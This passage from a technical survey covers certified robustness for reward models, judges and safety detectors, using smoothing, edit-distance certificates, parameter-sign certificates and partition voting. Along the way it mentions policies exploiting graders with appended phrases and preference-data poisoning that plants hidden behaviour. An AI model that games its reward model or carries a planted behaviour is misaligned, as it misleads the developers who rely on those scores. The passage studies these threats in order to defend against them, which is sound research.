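The decision stays the same as long as the right-hand side is above 0.5, so the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.98$, it is about 1.03. For several classes, Cullen and colleagues give the radius as $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the top two class probabilities. The two formulas agree when there are only two classes and their probabilities sum to 1.

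Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method samples noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound on $p$, which limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all produce the same decision, the 99% lower bound is 0.9954, so the radius cannot exceed about $2.6\sigma$, however reliable the grader is.

The same argument works for a score between 0 and 1. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for the kind of reward certification described earlier, working with the whole distribution of an agent's sampled rewards as well as their average. Applied to a grader, the idea is to treat "the score exceeds $t$" as a separate yes-or-no decision for each threshold $t$. If $p_t$ is its probability, then

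$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score at } x'] \;\ge\; \int_0^1 \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_t)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)dt.$$

This bound can be much tighter than one based on the average alone. If every noisy copy scores exactly 0.7, the integral shows that the average stays at 0.7 after any move. If we knew only that the average was 0.7, we could guarantee no more than 0.32 after a move of size $\sigma$.

None of this transfers directly to text, because adding 0.07 to a token has no meaning. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) points out that distances that compare inputs position by position apply only to inputs of equal length and exaggerate small misalignments. One extra word at the start of a response moves every later word out of place. A method can add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, but attackers edit the words. According to *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko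 and colleagues, 2025), certificates of this kind typically fail to cover even one insertion or deletion.

### Token substitutions and the knapsack bound

Noise applied to text must turn one text into another. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) study two kinds in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. Masking noise independently replaces each token with a blank marker with probability $m$. Uniform noise instead replaces the token with a different one chosen at random from the vocabulary.

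They find the worst-case grader by solving a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to fill a bag of fixed capacity. Each possible noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original text and whose value is its probability under the attacker's text. The items on which $f = 1$ must have a total weight of $p$, and the worst grader minimises their total value. The solution is to sort the items by value per unit of weight and pack those with the lowest ratios first, taking a fraction of the last item if necessary. In the special case of Gaussian smoothing, the items with the lowest ratios are those on one side of the flat boundary.

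For masking noise, the sum is short. Suppose the attacker replaces $r$ tokens. A noisy copy of the original that still shows any of those $r$ tokens cannot arise from the attacker's text, so its value is 0. Such copies have a total weight of $1-m^r$. The remaining copies hide all $r$ positions and are equally likely under either text. The worst grader packs the worthless copies first, which leaves

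$$g(x') \;\ge\; p - (1 - m^r) \;=\; p - 1 + m^r.$$

Uniform noise produces more groups of copies, because a random replacement can turn either text into the other. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting radius is at least as large as with masking for the same $p$ at ordinary noise rates. The advantage shrinks towards zero as the vocabulary grows.

No method that knows only $p$ can give a stronger bound, because the packing procedure constructs a grader that attains this one. If the grader outputs only 0 or 1, a version of the problem without fractional items can give a slightly higher bound, but solving it takes a lot of computation, and Chen and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. Larger improvements need more information about the grader. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring its behaviour around several texts at once, which would rule out many of the artificial worst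 cases.

*CluCERT*, the word-substitution method described earlier, fills the masked positions with synonyms so that the noisy copies remain readable. It first uses a language model to reduce the input to its most informative words, and Wang and colleagues compute the radius for this shortened text. This matters for graders because a single edit to the full response could change which words are kept, and so count as several edits to the shortened text.

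### Deletion noise and edit distance

Substitution certificates do not cover an added or missing word. *RS-Del* handles these edits by deleting each token at random with probability $d$. "The answer is 12" and "the answer is clearly 12" can both shrink to "answer 12", so their noisy copies overlap even though their lengths differ. The certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, although the noise only deletes tokens.

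If the deletion rate is the same for every text, the worst case over any mixture of $r$ edits is

$$g(x') \;\ge\; p - 1 + d^r.$$

The reasoning is the same as for masking. With probability $d^r$, the noise removes all $r$ tokens that the attacker would replace, and the remaining text could equally have come from the edited version. The formula requires independent deletions, and in practice $p$ must be a lower confidence bound. Substitutions are the worst case because each one removes an original token and adds a new one.

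With $p = 0.98$, $d = 0.95$ and a decision threshold of 0.5, the certified radius is 12 edits. The bound is $0.98 - 1 + 0.95^{12} = 0.520$ after 12 edits and falls to 0.493 after 13. If the attacker can only insert tokens, the bound is $p\,d^r$, which certifies 13 insertions. For an attacker who can only delete tokens, the certified radius is 62 deletions.

These radii require the grader to reach its decision from about 5% of the tokens. For a 200-token response, it must reach the same decision 98% of the time from around 10 scattered tokens.

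Longer responses do not ease this trade-off. Even with $p = 1$, certifying $r$ edits requires $d^r \ge 0.5$, so the method can keep at most about $0.69/r$ of the tokens on average. To certify edits to 10% of a response, it can keep at most about seven tokens on average, whether the response has 100 tokens or 1,000.

*AdaptDel* makes better use of long texts by deleting a larger share of their words. Its deletion rate for a text of $n$ words is $1 - k/n$, which keeps about $k$ words on average, subject to a minimum rate for short texts. The simple formula for the bound no longer holds, because an attacker who changes the text's length also changes the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues instead calculate a bound for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to $r$, and use the worst one.

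On SpamAssassin, a spam-classification dataset of emails, the mean certified radius rose from 5.03 words with a fixed 90% rate to 6.25 with the adaptive rate. A variant that tunes the number of words kept for each range of text lengths reached 12.35. On IMDB film reviews, the adaptive rate raised the mean from 2.35 to 2.86.

*RS-Del* can also delete chunks larger than a word, such as whole machine instructions in a program, and then certifies against changes in up to a certain number of chunks. For a process reward model, the natural chunk would be a reasoning step. The certificate would cover any rewriting within a few steps, but the model would have to grade solutions with most of their steps missing.

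### Certified sizes for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues certified language models that they had prompted to detect harmful requests, using 50 requests from the public AdvBench collection. With GPT-4o as the detector and uniform noise on 10% of tokens, the average certified radius was 2.02 token substitutions. Smaller open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 1.02 to 1.86 under the same noise.

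In a second experiment, they modelled attacks that append text to a request. They left the first ten tokens untouched, added 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end, and applied noise to everything after the first ten tokens. With uniform noise on 25% of these tokens, a Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 substitutions within the noisy region. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions, so it does not guarantee robustness to an attacker who appends any six tokens.

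Raising the noise rate increases the radius but also removes more information. In the second experiment, the average radius was 11.47 at 50% noise. It was infinite at 100% because the noisy region contained nothing from the original, so the detector effectively classified only the first ten tokens.

These results depend on a low decision threshold of 0.000046, which means the smoothed detector flags a request if it classifies as few as 46 of every million noisy copies as harmful. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, so that the detector would not flag everything. When they raised it to 0.1 or 0.5, the mean radius fell to zero for both kinds of noise in the six configurations they tested.

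This follows from the masking formula. With $m = 0.1$ and a perfect $p$ of 1, the bound after one substitution is 0.1, far below 0.5. After four substitutions the bound is 0.0001, which still meets the low threshold, but a fifth lowers it to 0.00001, which is too low. No request can have a radius above four at this noise rate, however obviously harmful it is.

### From detectors to reward models

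The mathematics applies to any grader with a bounded output, so a developer could smooth a reward model in the same way. One arXiv search for input certificates on reward models trained from preferences found none. The closest match was Ono and colleagues' method, which perturbs the weights of the reward head.

The low threshold does not work for comparisons between responses, because if 46 votes in a million were enough to prefer one response, the grader could prefer response A to response B and also B to A. A comparison needs a threshold of 0.5, and the masking bound can then certify a single substitution only if the noise hides at least half of the text. The average of 2.02 therefore does not estimate what a preference-trained reward model would achieve.

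The low threshold could suit a judge that accepts or rejects responses. The developer could reject any response that fails on even a tiny share of its noisy copies, which would make rejections easy to certify. *RS-Del* has adjustable thresholds for similar cases, where one kind of error matters more than the other. But noise can make a correct response look wrong, so the judge would reject more correct responses.

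Smoothed scores can also support a certificate for training. By the masking argument, $r$ substitutions in one response move its smoothed score by at most $1 - m^r$ in either direction. In a group of $K$ responses, the response's advantage then moves by at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)(1-m^r).$$

With eight responses and $m = 0.95$, one substitution can change the advantage by at most 0.044. If the advantage is further from zero than that, its sign is certified. Ten substitutions can change it by up to 0.35, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

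For some tasks, a large radius would be a fault. A detector that always agrees with a human reader must have a radius below the smallest number of tokens whose removal eliminates a request's harmful meaning. Chen and colleagues, who define this number, estimated the resulting limit at 2.12 on average for the AdvBench requests, so GPT-4o's 2.02 is close to the most a correct detector could achieve.

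One wrong digit in the final answer makes a correct mathematics solution incorrect. A judge with a certified radius of one token around the correct solution would also have to accept the version with the wrong digit. Smoothing does not produce such a certificate for a judge that relies on the digit. If the judge guesses at random whenever the digit is missing, then $p = 1 - d/2$, and the bound after one edit is $d/2$, which is always below 0.5.

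Certificates over edits are more useful when the quality of a response depends on many words, as with tone or helpfulness. Even then, they fall further below the estimated human limit as texts get longer. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate of that limit rose from 2.12 to 14.60 substitutions, while the certified average for Llama-3-8B with 25% uniform noise rose from 1.06 to 6.62. Most of the gap came from using uniform noise, which hides important tokens as often as the rest.

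An insertion certificate could still rule out some known exploits. If a judge rejects a wrong answer with a certified radius of 13 insertions, no added phrase of up to 13 tokens can make the judge accept it. That would cover short claims of correctness and strings of symbols added to that answer. It would not cover the 100-token additions that Tiwari and colleagues found by gradient search, or a policy that drops the answer and writes only an opening sentence.

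### The price in accuracy

A certificate applies only to the smoothed grader, so the smoothed grader must supply the reward. Ordinary models perform poorly on text with most of its words missing, so Huang and colleagues train their classifiers on randomly shortened texts. Chen and colleagues instead use another model to reconstruct the noisy text before the detector reads it.

*AdaptDel* reports the remaining loss of accuracy on four classification tasks, all using RoBERTa, a small language model. The table shows its results at minimum deletion rates of 90% and 95%. A misclassified text counts as having a radius of zero.

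| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy, 90% minimum | Mean radius in words | Accuracy, 95% minimum | Mean radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-star Yelp ratings | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 | 48.4% | 1.41 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 | 85.3% | 4.26 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 | 96.2% | 9.64 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 | 97.7% | 11.58 |

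Smoothing barely reduces accuracy when the evidence is repeated throughout a text. A few words are usually enough to recognise spam, but telling a three-star Yelp review from a four-star one takes more detail. Accuracy on the Yelp task falls by 12 to 21 percentage points for a radius of about one word. Yelp reviews are also shorter, averaging 134 words compared with 228 to 270 for the other tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

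Reward models often have to choose between two fairly good responses, which is more like the Yelp task than spam detection. Checking an argument would probably be harder still. To detect a contradiction between two words, the grader needs both of them, and at a 95% deletion rate only one noisy copy in 400 keeps both.

A less accurate grader can do more harm during optimisation than the edits that smoothing prevents. A developer therefore cannot tell from certified radii alone whether smoothing is worthwhile, and would also need to compare the gold reward that policies reach when optimised against the smoothed and unsmoothed graders.

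### The price in model calls

*AdaptDel* uses 5,000 model calls per text, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it. With a model as small as RoBERTa, this takes about two to four seconds per text on one A100 graphics processor. The calls take less compute than normal ones because the noisy copies are short. Computing the radius takes less than 5% of the total time.

Chen and colleagues used a million samples per request because their certificates require a $p$ extremely close to 1. They calculated that 10,000 samples would have reduced the mean radius with uniform noise from 1.63 to 1.37. The 99% confidence level applies to each request separately, so up to about ten of every 1,000 certificates could be wrong.

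One method avoids most of these calls by weakening the guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a proxy that approves an input if the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a calibration set, typically 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs, and choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves inputs that the full certificate rejects.

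The calibration allows for attacks by aiming for a lower error rate than the one promised. In an experiment on images with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.14, the promised rate was 5%. The Gaussian bound turns this into a target of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{0.14}{0.5}\right) \approx 2.7\%$$

on unperturbed inputs. No perturbation within the radius can then raise the expected rate above 5%. Certification itself takes one model call instead of 1,950. Choosing the label takes another 50 calls, which brings the total to 51 instead of 2,000.

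The proxy certifies fewer inputs than the full certificate, especially at larger radii. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on news articles sorted into four topics, with attackers who insert words. For one insertion, the full certificate certified 89.3% of articles and the proxy 70.7%. For three insertions, the figures were 61.8% and 23.9%. A developer can run the full certificate on the inputs the proxy fails to certify. In the image experiment, this recovered the full certificate's coverage but reduced the number of calls by a factor of only 2.4.

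The 5% is an average over future inputs and calibration sets, so the proxy gives no proof about any particular input. The figure also assumes that the unperturbed inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues explicitly exclude adversaries who control that distribution, but a policy in training controls it. They suggest recalibrating on recent inputs when the distribution shifts, but a developer who did this after every policy update would lose much of the saving. Between updates, the policy could still move towards responses that the proxy wrongly approves.

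### Certificates from the network's structure

Some methods obtain a guarantee for each input from a single pass through the network. They use the network's weights instead of random samples. One approach limits the Lipschitz constant, which Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes as a measure of worst-case sensitivity to small changes in the input. A function $s$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

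$$|s(x)-s(x')| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs.

Bounding how much each edit can change a score suits reward models well because the bound applies directly to their output. If one edit can change a response's score by at most 0.5, and the response leads another by 2 points, then three edits to it cannot reverse the preference. The calculation needs no noisy copies of the response, and the grader reads the whole text.

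In 2024, Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher built text classifiers of this kind with certificates over edit distance. Their method works only for convolutional networks, an older design that combines neighbouring words through fixed filters. *AdaptDel* reports that the method has significantly lower accuracy and certified robustness than smoothing.

Transformers are harder to constrain. The simplest bound for a deep network multiplies the Lipschitz constants of its layers, so 24 layers with a constant of 1.2 each give a bound of about 80, even if the network's real sensitivity is much lower. Standard self-attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, because its attention weights depend on products of the inputs and its sensitivity can grow without limit as the inputs grow. Developers can alter the attention mechanism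 or restrict its inputs, but the result is no longer an ordinary pretrained language model with a reward head.

Interval bound propagation follows a whole set of inputs through the network. For text, the set might allow each word to be replaced by any synonym on a list. The method computes the lowest and highest value that each component of a word's vector can take, and then carries these intervals through every layer. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, an interval with centre $c$ and half-width $h$ becomes

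$$c' = Wc+b, \qquad h' = |W|\,h,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. If the lowest possible score of one response is still above the highest possible score of the other, the preference is certified. All the words can change at once, but only to synonyms on the list.

The intervals tend to become too wide to be useful, because the method treats related quantities as independent. If $u$ lies between −1 and 1, then $u - u$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2. Attention repeatedly multiplies and adds quantities that depend on the same words, so these errors build up over many layers. Training a network to keep its intervals narrow helps, but it restricts what the network can learn and takes a lot of compute for a large model.

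Zargarbashi and colleagues say verification methods are typically limited to smaller models with known architectures, because they need access to the weights and often have to be adapted to new types of layer. The ImageNet results they collect also show these methods can be much less accurate than smoothing. At a radius of 0.14, a smoothed convolutional network was both correct and certified on 56.1% of images, compared with 41.2% for the best single-pass method and 21.7% and 17.3% for two transformers trained for certification.

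## Certificates over the reward model's parameters and training labels

A certificate over text assumes a fixed reward model and an attacker who can change the response. A certificate can also hold the response fixed and cover changes to the reward model's parameters or the preference data it was trained on. This suits a policy in training, because each new response can have its own certified radius.

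### How far the final layer must move

Ono and colleagues certify the sign of a response's advantage, which decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. In a typical reward model, a large network converts the prompt and response into a vector of features $h$, and a final linear layer, called the head, turns the features into a score $w^\top h + b$. Subtracting the group average cancels $b$, so the advantage of response $j$ is

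$$A_j = w^\top (h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average feature vector of the responses in the group.

If the head changes from $w$ to $w+\delta$, the advantage changes by $\delta^\top(h_j-\bar h)$. Among all changes of length at most $\varepsilon$, the most damaging one lies along the line of $h_j-\bar h$, and it shifts the advantage by $\varepsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. The sign can flip only if this shift is at least as large as the advantage itself, so the certified radius is

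$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

The radius is the absolute value of the advantage divided by the response's feature deviation, which measures how unusual the response is within its group. A response with an advantage of 0.8 and a feature deviation of 2 has a radius of 0.4, so no change to the head shorter than 0.4 can flip the advantage's sign. With an advantage of 0.2 and a deviation of 4, the radius is 0.05. No radius can exceed the length of the head's weight vector $w$, because subtracting $w$ from the head reduces every advantage to zero. Gaussian smoothing of the head gives the same radius.

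### From a radius to a training weight

Ono and colleagues use the radius in a training method called SignCert-PO. It replaces each advantage with its worst value over all heads within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. A positive advantage falls by $\varepsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$ and a negative one rises by the same amount. In both cases the result is

$$\tilde A_j = \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}\right)A_j.$$

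With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the response with a radius of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.75, so training uses an advantage of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The response with a radius of 0.05 gets a weight of −1. Its advantage changes from 0.2 to −0.2, so training makes it less likely even though the reward model scored it above average.

These reversals are common because SignCert-PO keeps negative weights. For each batch of responses, it sets $\varepsilon$ to a chosen quantile of the radii rather than basing it on an estimate of the reward model's error. The resulting weight is a rule of thumb, although the radius it uses is proved. At a quantile of 0.4, SignCert-PO reverses the updates for about 40% of responses, and it would do the same with a nearly perfect reward model.

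The method adds little computation because the reward model has already computed the features. A training step with a 1-billion-parameter policy took 7.47 seconds, about the same as without the weights.

### Results on summaries and instructions

Ono and colleagues tested the method with the gold-reward design on summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). The policies were Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the gold grader scores the policy's response higher than a reference answer.

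The baseline is Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. The other methods compared are an ensemble of three reward models; BSPO, which discourages responses that the original policy would rarely produce; and AdvPO, a worst-case method from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024).

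| Win rate (%) | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
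| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. Its largest gain over the baseline was on summarisation with Pythia 1B, where it won 60.0% of comparisons and the baseline won 21.0%. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same task, it did no better than the baseline, and BSPO did much better than both. On AlpacaFarm, the baseline made both policies worse than they were before training, while SignCert-PO improved them.

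The methods kept the same ranking on Pythia 1B when Ono and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B as an independent judge instead of the gold model, although the win rates fell to 43.7% for SignCert-PO and 13.3% for the baseline.

### How much the certificate contributes

Much of the 39-point gap with Pythia 1B comes from a late collapse in the baseline, whose win rate peaked at 55.8% during training and then fell to 21.0%. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Stopping the baseline at its peak would therefore have closed most of the gap, but finding that peak requires gold scores.

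A simpler rule also achieves most of the gain. Ono and colleagues tried weights that depended only on the size of the advantage, not on feature deviation, and the win rate reached 54.3%. Feature deviation varied little between the responses with the highest and lowest weights. In the toy problem that motivated the method, by contrast, the exploitative actions had large advantages and unusual features. In the language-model runs, SignCert-PO mainly discounted responses that the reward model scored close to average.

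The gain also depends on choosing the right quantile. With Pythia 1B, a quantile of 0.1 gave a win rate of 20.3%, no better than the baseline, while 0.4 gave 60.0% and 0.5 gave 53.4%. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by gold-reward win rate on the evaluation prompts. In practice a developer has no gold reward to tune with, so the published figures are closer to what good tuning could achieve than to what a developer should expect.

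SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty. With a very weak penalty of $\beta = 0.001$, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and the baseline.

More preference data did not always help either. When the researchers generated 20 times as many preference pairs, about 2.3 million, the Pythia 1B reward model overfitted. The baseline then won 64.1% of comparisons, while SignCert-PO won between 43.0% and 56.1%, depending on the quantile. The quantile with the lowest win rate also had the highest reward-model accuracy on the policy's responses, at 69.2%, so keeping a policy where its reward model is accurate can evidently also prevent it from improving.

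### Errors outside the final layer

The proof covers changes to the head alone, but Ono and colleagues trained the whole reward model in their experiments, and its mistakes could just as well be in the features. For changes to all parameters $\theta$, they use the approximate radius

$$\Delta_j^{\text{full}} = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert\nabla_\theta A_j\rVert}.$$

This radius can never be larger than the head radius, because the gradient contains $h_j-\bar h$ and a component for the rest of the network. If that component has length 3 and the feature deviation is 2, the gradient has length $\sqrt{13}\approx 3.6$. The radius of the response with an advantage of 0.8 falls from 0.4 to about 0.22. Even this smaller radius is not a certificate, because it treats the network as linear near its current parameters. For larger reward models, it also took too much computation to calculate during training.

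The head radius still ranks responses fairly well. The researchers added random noise to the whole reward model and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. The rank correlation between this rate and the head radius was 0.72, and it was 0.67 when they added the noise to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. But random noise is a much weaker test than a worst-case change.

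There is also no proof that the true reward corresponds to any head within $\varepsilon$ of the learned one, so a reward model can be wrong about a response with a large radius.

### One shared worst case

AdvPO tries to connect the range of possible heads to the true reward. Zhang and colleagues build this range from the data used to train the reward model. They add up the feature vectors of all the training responses in a matrix

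$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top,$$

and allow every head $w'$ for which $(w'-w)^\top M (w'-w) \le b^2$. A response's score can then move by at most

$$b\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1}h}.$$

This limit is small for responses that resemble the training data. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and 99 training responses have unit-length features that all point in one direction. In that direction $M$ equals 100, so a similar response has an uncertainty of $b/10$. A response whose features point in an unseen direction has an uncertainty of $b$.

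Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the true reward differs from the predicted one by no more than this limit plus a constant. This bounds the grader's error, which the sign-preservation radius does not do. But the proof assumes an infinitely wide network and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The constant is the same for every response, so they drop it when comparing uncertainties. The limit is therefore better suited to ranking responses by uncertainty than to certifying any one score.

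AdvPO trains the policy against the worst head in this range. To avoid too much pessimism, it measures the policy's average reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. If $g$ is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the references, the worst head lowers the objective by $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$. Suppose half of the policy's responses differ from the references in one direction and half differ equally in the opposite direction. Then $g$ is zero and so is the penalty, because any head that lowers the scores of one half raises those of the other by the same amount. Penalising each response separately would count both halves as uncertain.

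SignCert-PO is more pessimistic because it assumes a different worst head for each response, although only one head can be correct. This lets it discount one unreliable response without affecting the rest of the group. Ono and colleagues argue that a shared worst case cannot do this because it applies the same correction to every response. Their results mostly favour SignCert-PO, but they found no public code for AdvPO and wrote their own version. AdvPO also needs the reward model's training data, which a developer who downloads someone else's reward model may not have.

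### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. A common formula subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score:

$$r_{\text{ens}} = \text{average} - \gamma \times \text{variance}.$$

If three models score a response 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, its reward with $\gamma = 0.5$ is about 1.99. If they score it 0, 2 and 4, the average is still 2 but the reward is about 0.67. A policy therefore gains less from responses that only one model overrates.

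An ensemble offers no certificate, because its members can agree on a mistake. Ono and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that policies still exploited irrelevant features that every member of an ensemble rewarded. In the Pythia 1B experiment, the ensemble's win rate was only 6.1% with 410-million-parameter members and 5.9% with 1-billion-parameter ones.

The members of a reward model ensemble usually learn from the same preference data and differ only in their random seeds, so one corrupted label can affect all of them. Training each member on separate data limits the effect of a corrupted label to one member, which makes a certificate possible.

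### Partition voting against corrupted labels

Attackers may need to corrupt very little preference data. *SAFER* (2025) cites one attack that succeeded by flipping 0.3% of preference labels and another that planted harmful hidden behaviour by poisoning 0.5% of the data. In the experiments of *Best-of-Venom* (2024), poisoned reward models were about as accurate on clean preference pairs as unpoisoned ones, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the poisoning.

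Partition voting limits what any such attack can do. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed it for classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and the same argument works for a comparison between two responses. Suppose a developer divides the preference pairs into 51 separate parts and trains one reward model on each. For one prompt, 40 of the models score response A higher and 11 score response B higher. An attacker who changes one preference pair can affect only the model trained on that pair. At worst, that model switches its vote from A to B, which reduces A's lead of 29 by two. After 14 changes, A still wins by at least 26 to 25, but a fifteenth could reverse the result.

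In general, the verdict is certified against $k$ changes if

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the numbers of votes for the winner and the runner-up. The proof assumes that one changed pair gives the attacker complete control over a model, so it covers any change to the pair, including new text. It also does not require clean data to begin with. If at most 14 of the collected pairs are corrupt, the verdict is the same as it would have been without the corruption.

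The guarantee depends on how the developer assigns pairs to parts. The version in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) assigns each example by a hash, a fixed scrambling function, of both the input and the label. Flipping a label could then move a pair to another part and change two models, reducing the guarantee from 14 flips to seven. A developer can avoid this by hashing only the text, with the two responses in alphabetical order. The guarantee also requires reproducible training, so that an unchanged part always yields the same model.

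Each model sees only a small share of the data, which limits how many changes the method can cover. Certifying against 300 flips in 100,000 preference pairs (0.3%) takes at least 601 models, even if their vote is unanimous, and each would have only about 166 pairs to learn from. The limit also depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of photographs.

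According to the lethal dose conjecture, a dataset of size $N$ can tolerate at most roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples, whatever the defence, where $n$ is the number of examples the most efficient learner needs for the task. Partition voting reaches this limit to within a constant factor when its models learn as efficiently as possible. Reward models that start from a strong pretrained network and need few preference pairs would therefore benefit most. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes several variants, including one that trains models on random, overlapping subsets and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

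### Voting by policies and by reward models

No published work appears to apply partition voting to reward models. The closest is Ghitu and Wicker's *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). They split Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset into 20 parts and trained a policy on each with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The 20 policies then voted on every token of a response.

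The basic method certified the first token against one changed pair for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. Against nine changed pairs, the maximum possible with 20 voters, it certified the first token for 10% to 46% of prompts. The certified opening of a response averaged about six tokens against one change and half a token or less against nine. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised these averages to about eight tokens and one token.

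The vote did much better against a real attack than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker corrupted 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificate covers, to make a policy mention a chosen target, such as Tesla or Starbucks, in its responses. Where the attack worked best, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single policy and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble.

*COPA* (2022) applies partition voting to policies in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded experience. Its policies vote on which action to take.

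Reward models should be easier to certify than text generators. A comparison has only two outcomes, whereas a policy chooses each token from tens of thousands, and one changed token can alter all the later ones. Reinforcement learning needs numbers as well as comparisons, but a developer could calculate a response's advantage under every reward model and use the median. The median has the same sign as the majority, so if 40 of 51 models give a response a positive advantage, no change to 14 preference pairs can make the median negative.

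This would certify the same sign as SignCert-PO, but against a concrete attack on the data. But it would apply to each group of responses separately, not to a whole training run. Corrupted pairs could still flip close votes, and the resulting updates would affect which responses the policy writes next. The developer would also have to run 51 reward models on every response. Ghitu and Wicker found that 500 small models took 150 seconds to answer one request when run in turn on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

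### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many preference pairs an attacker must add to make training produce a chosen policy. They assume the attacker knows the whole set-up and can write responses with any desired features.

For RLHF they prove only upper bounds on how many poisoned pairs an attack needs. These bounds don't assure a defender of safety, because a better attack might need fewer pairs. They can also be very loose. With 1,000 clean pairs, a target reward function whose parameter vector has length 1, and a regularisation strength of 1, one of the bounds is about 7,200 poisoned pairs. The attacks that *SAFER* cites poisoned less than 1% of the data, although they aimed only to plant a hidden behaviour, which is less ambitious than controlling the whole policy.

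For DPO they also prove a lower bound, which does help a defender. If $D$ is the distance between the target policy's parameters and those of the reference policy, less a small tolerance, the attacker needs at least

$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda D^2}{2\,\xi}\right\rceil - n$$

pairs, where $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation, $\xi \approx 0.278$ and $n$ is the number of clean pairs. With $\lambda = 1$ and $D = 10$, an attacker who supplies all the data needs at least 360 pairs. If there are already 1,000 clean pairs, the bound is −640 and guarantees nothing. Clean data should normally make an attack harder, but the bound subtracts every clean pair as if it might already favour the attacker's target.

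### Limits on how far bad data can move a reward model

Differential privacy can also limit the effect of corrupted pairs. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply it only to reward model training. In its simplest form, differential privacy ensures that changing one preference record multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget. Changing $k$ records multiplies that probability by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$.

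Suppose private training has a 1% chance of producing a reward model that prefers response B to response A. With $\epsilon = 1$, changing three training pairs can raise this chance to at most 20%, and changing four can raise it to at most 55%. Cho and Sun study privacy and policy quality, and do not present their method as a defence against poisoning. Their definition of privacy also allows a small additional probability of failure, which weakens the guarantee slightly.

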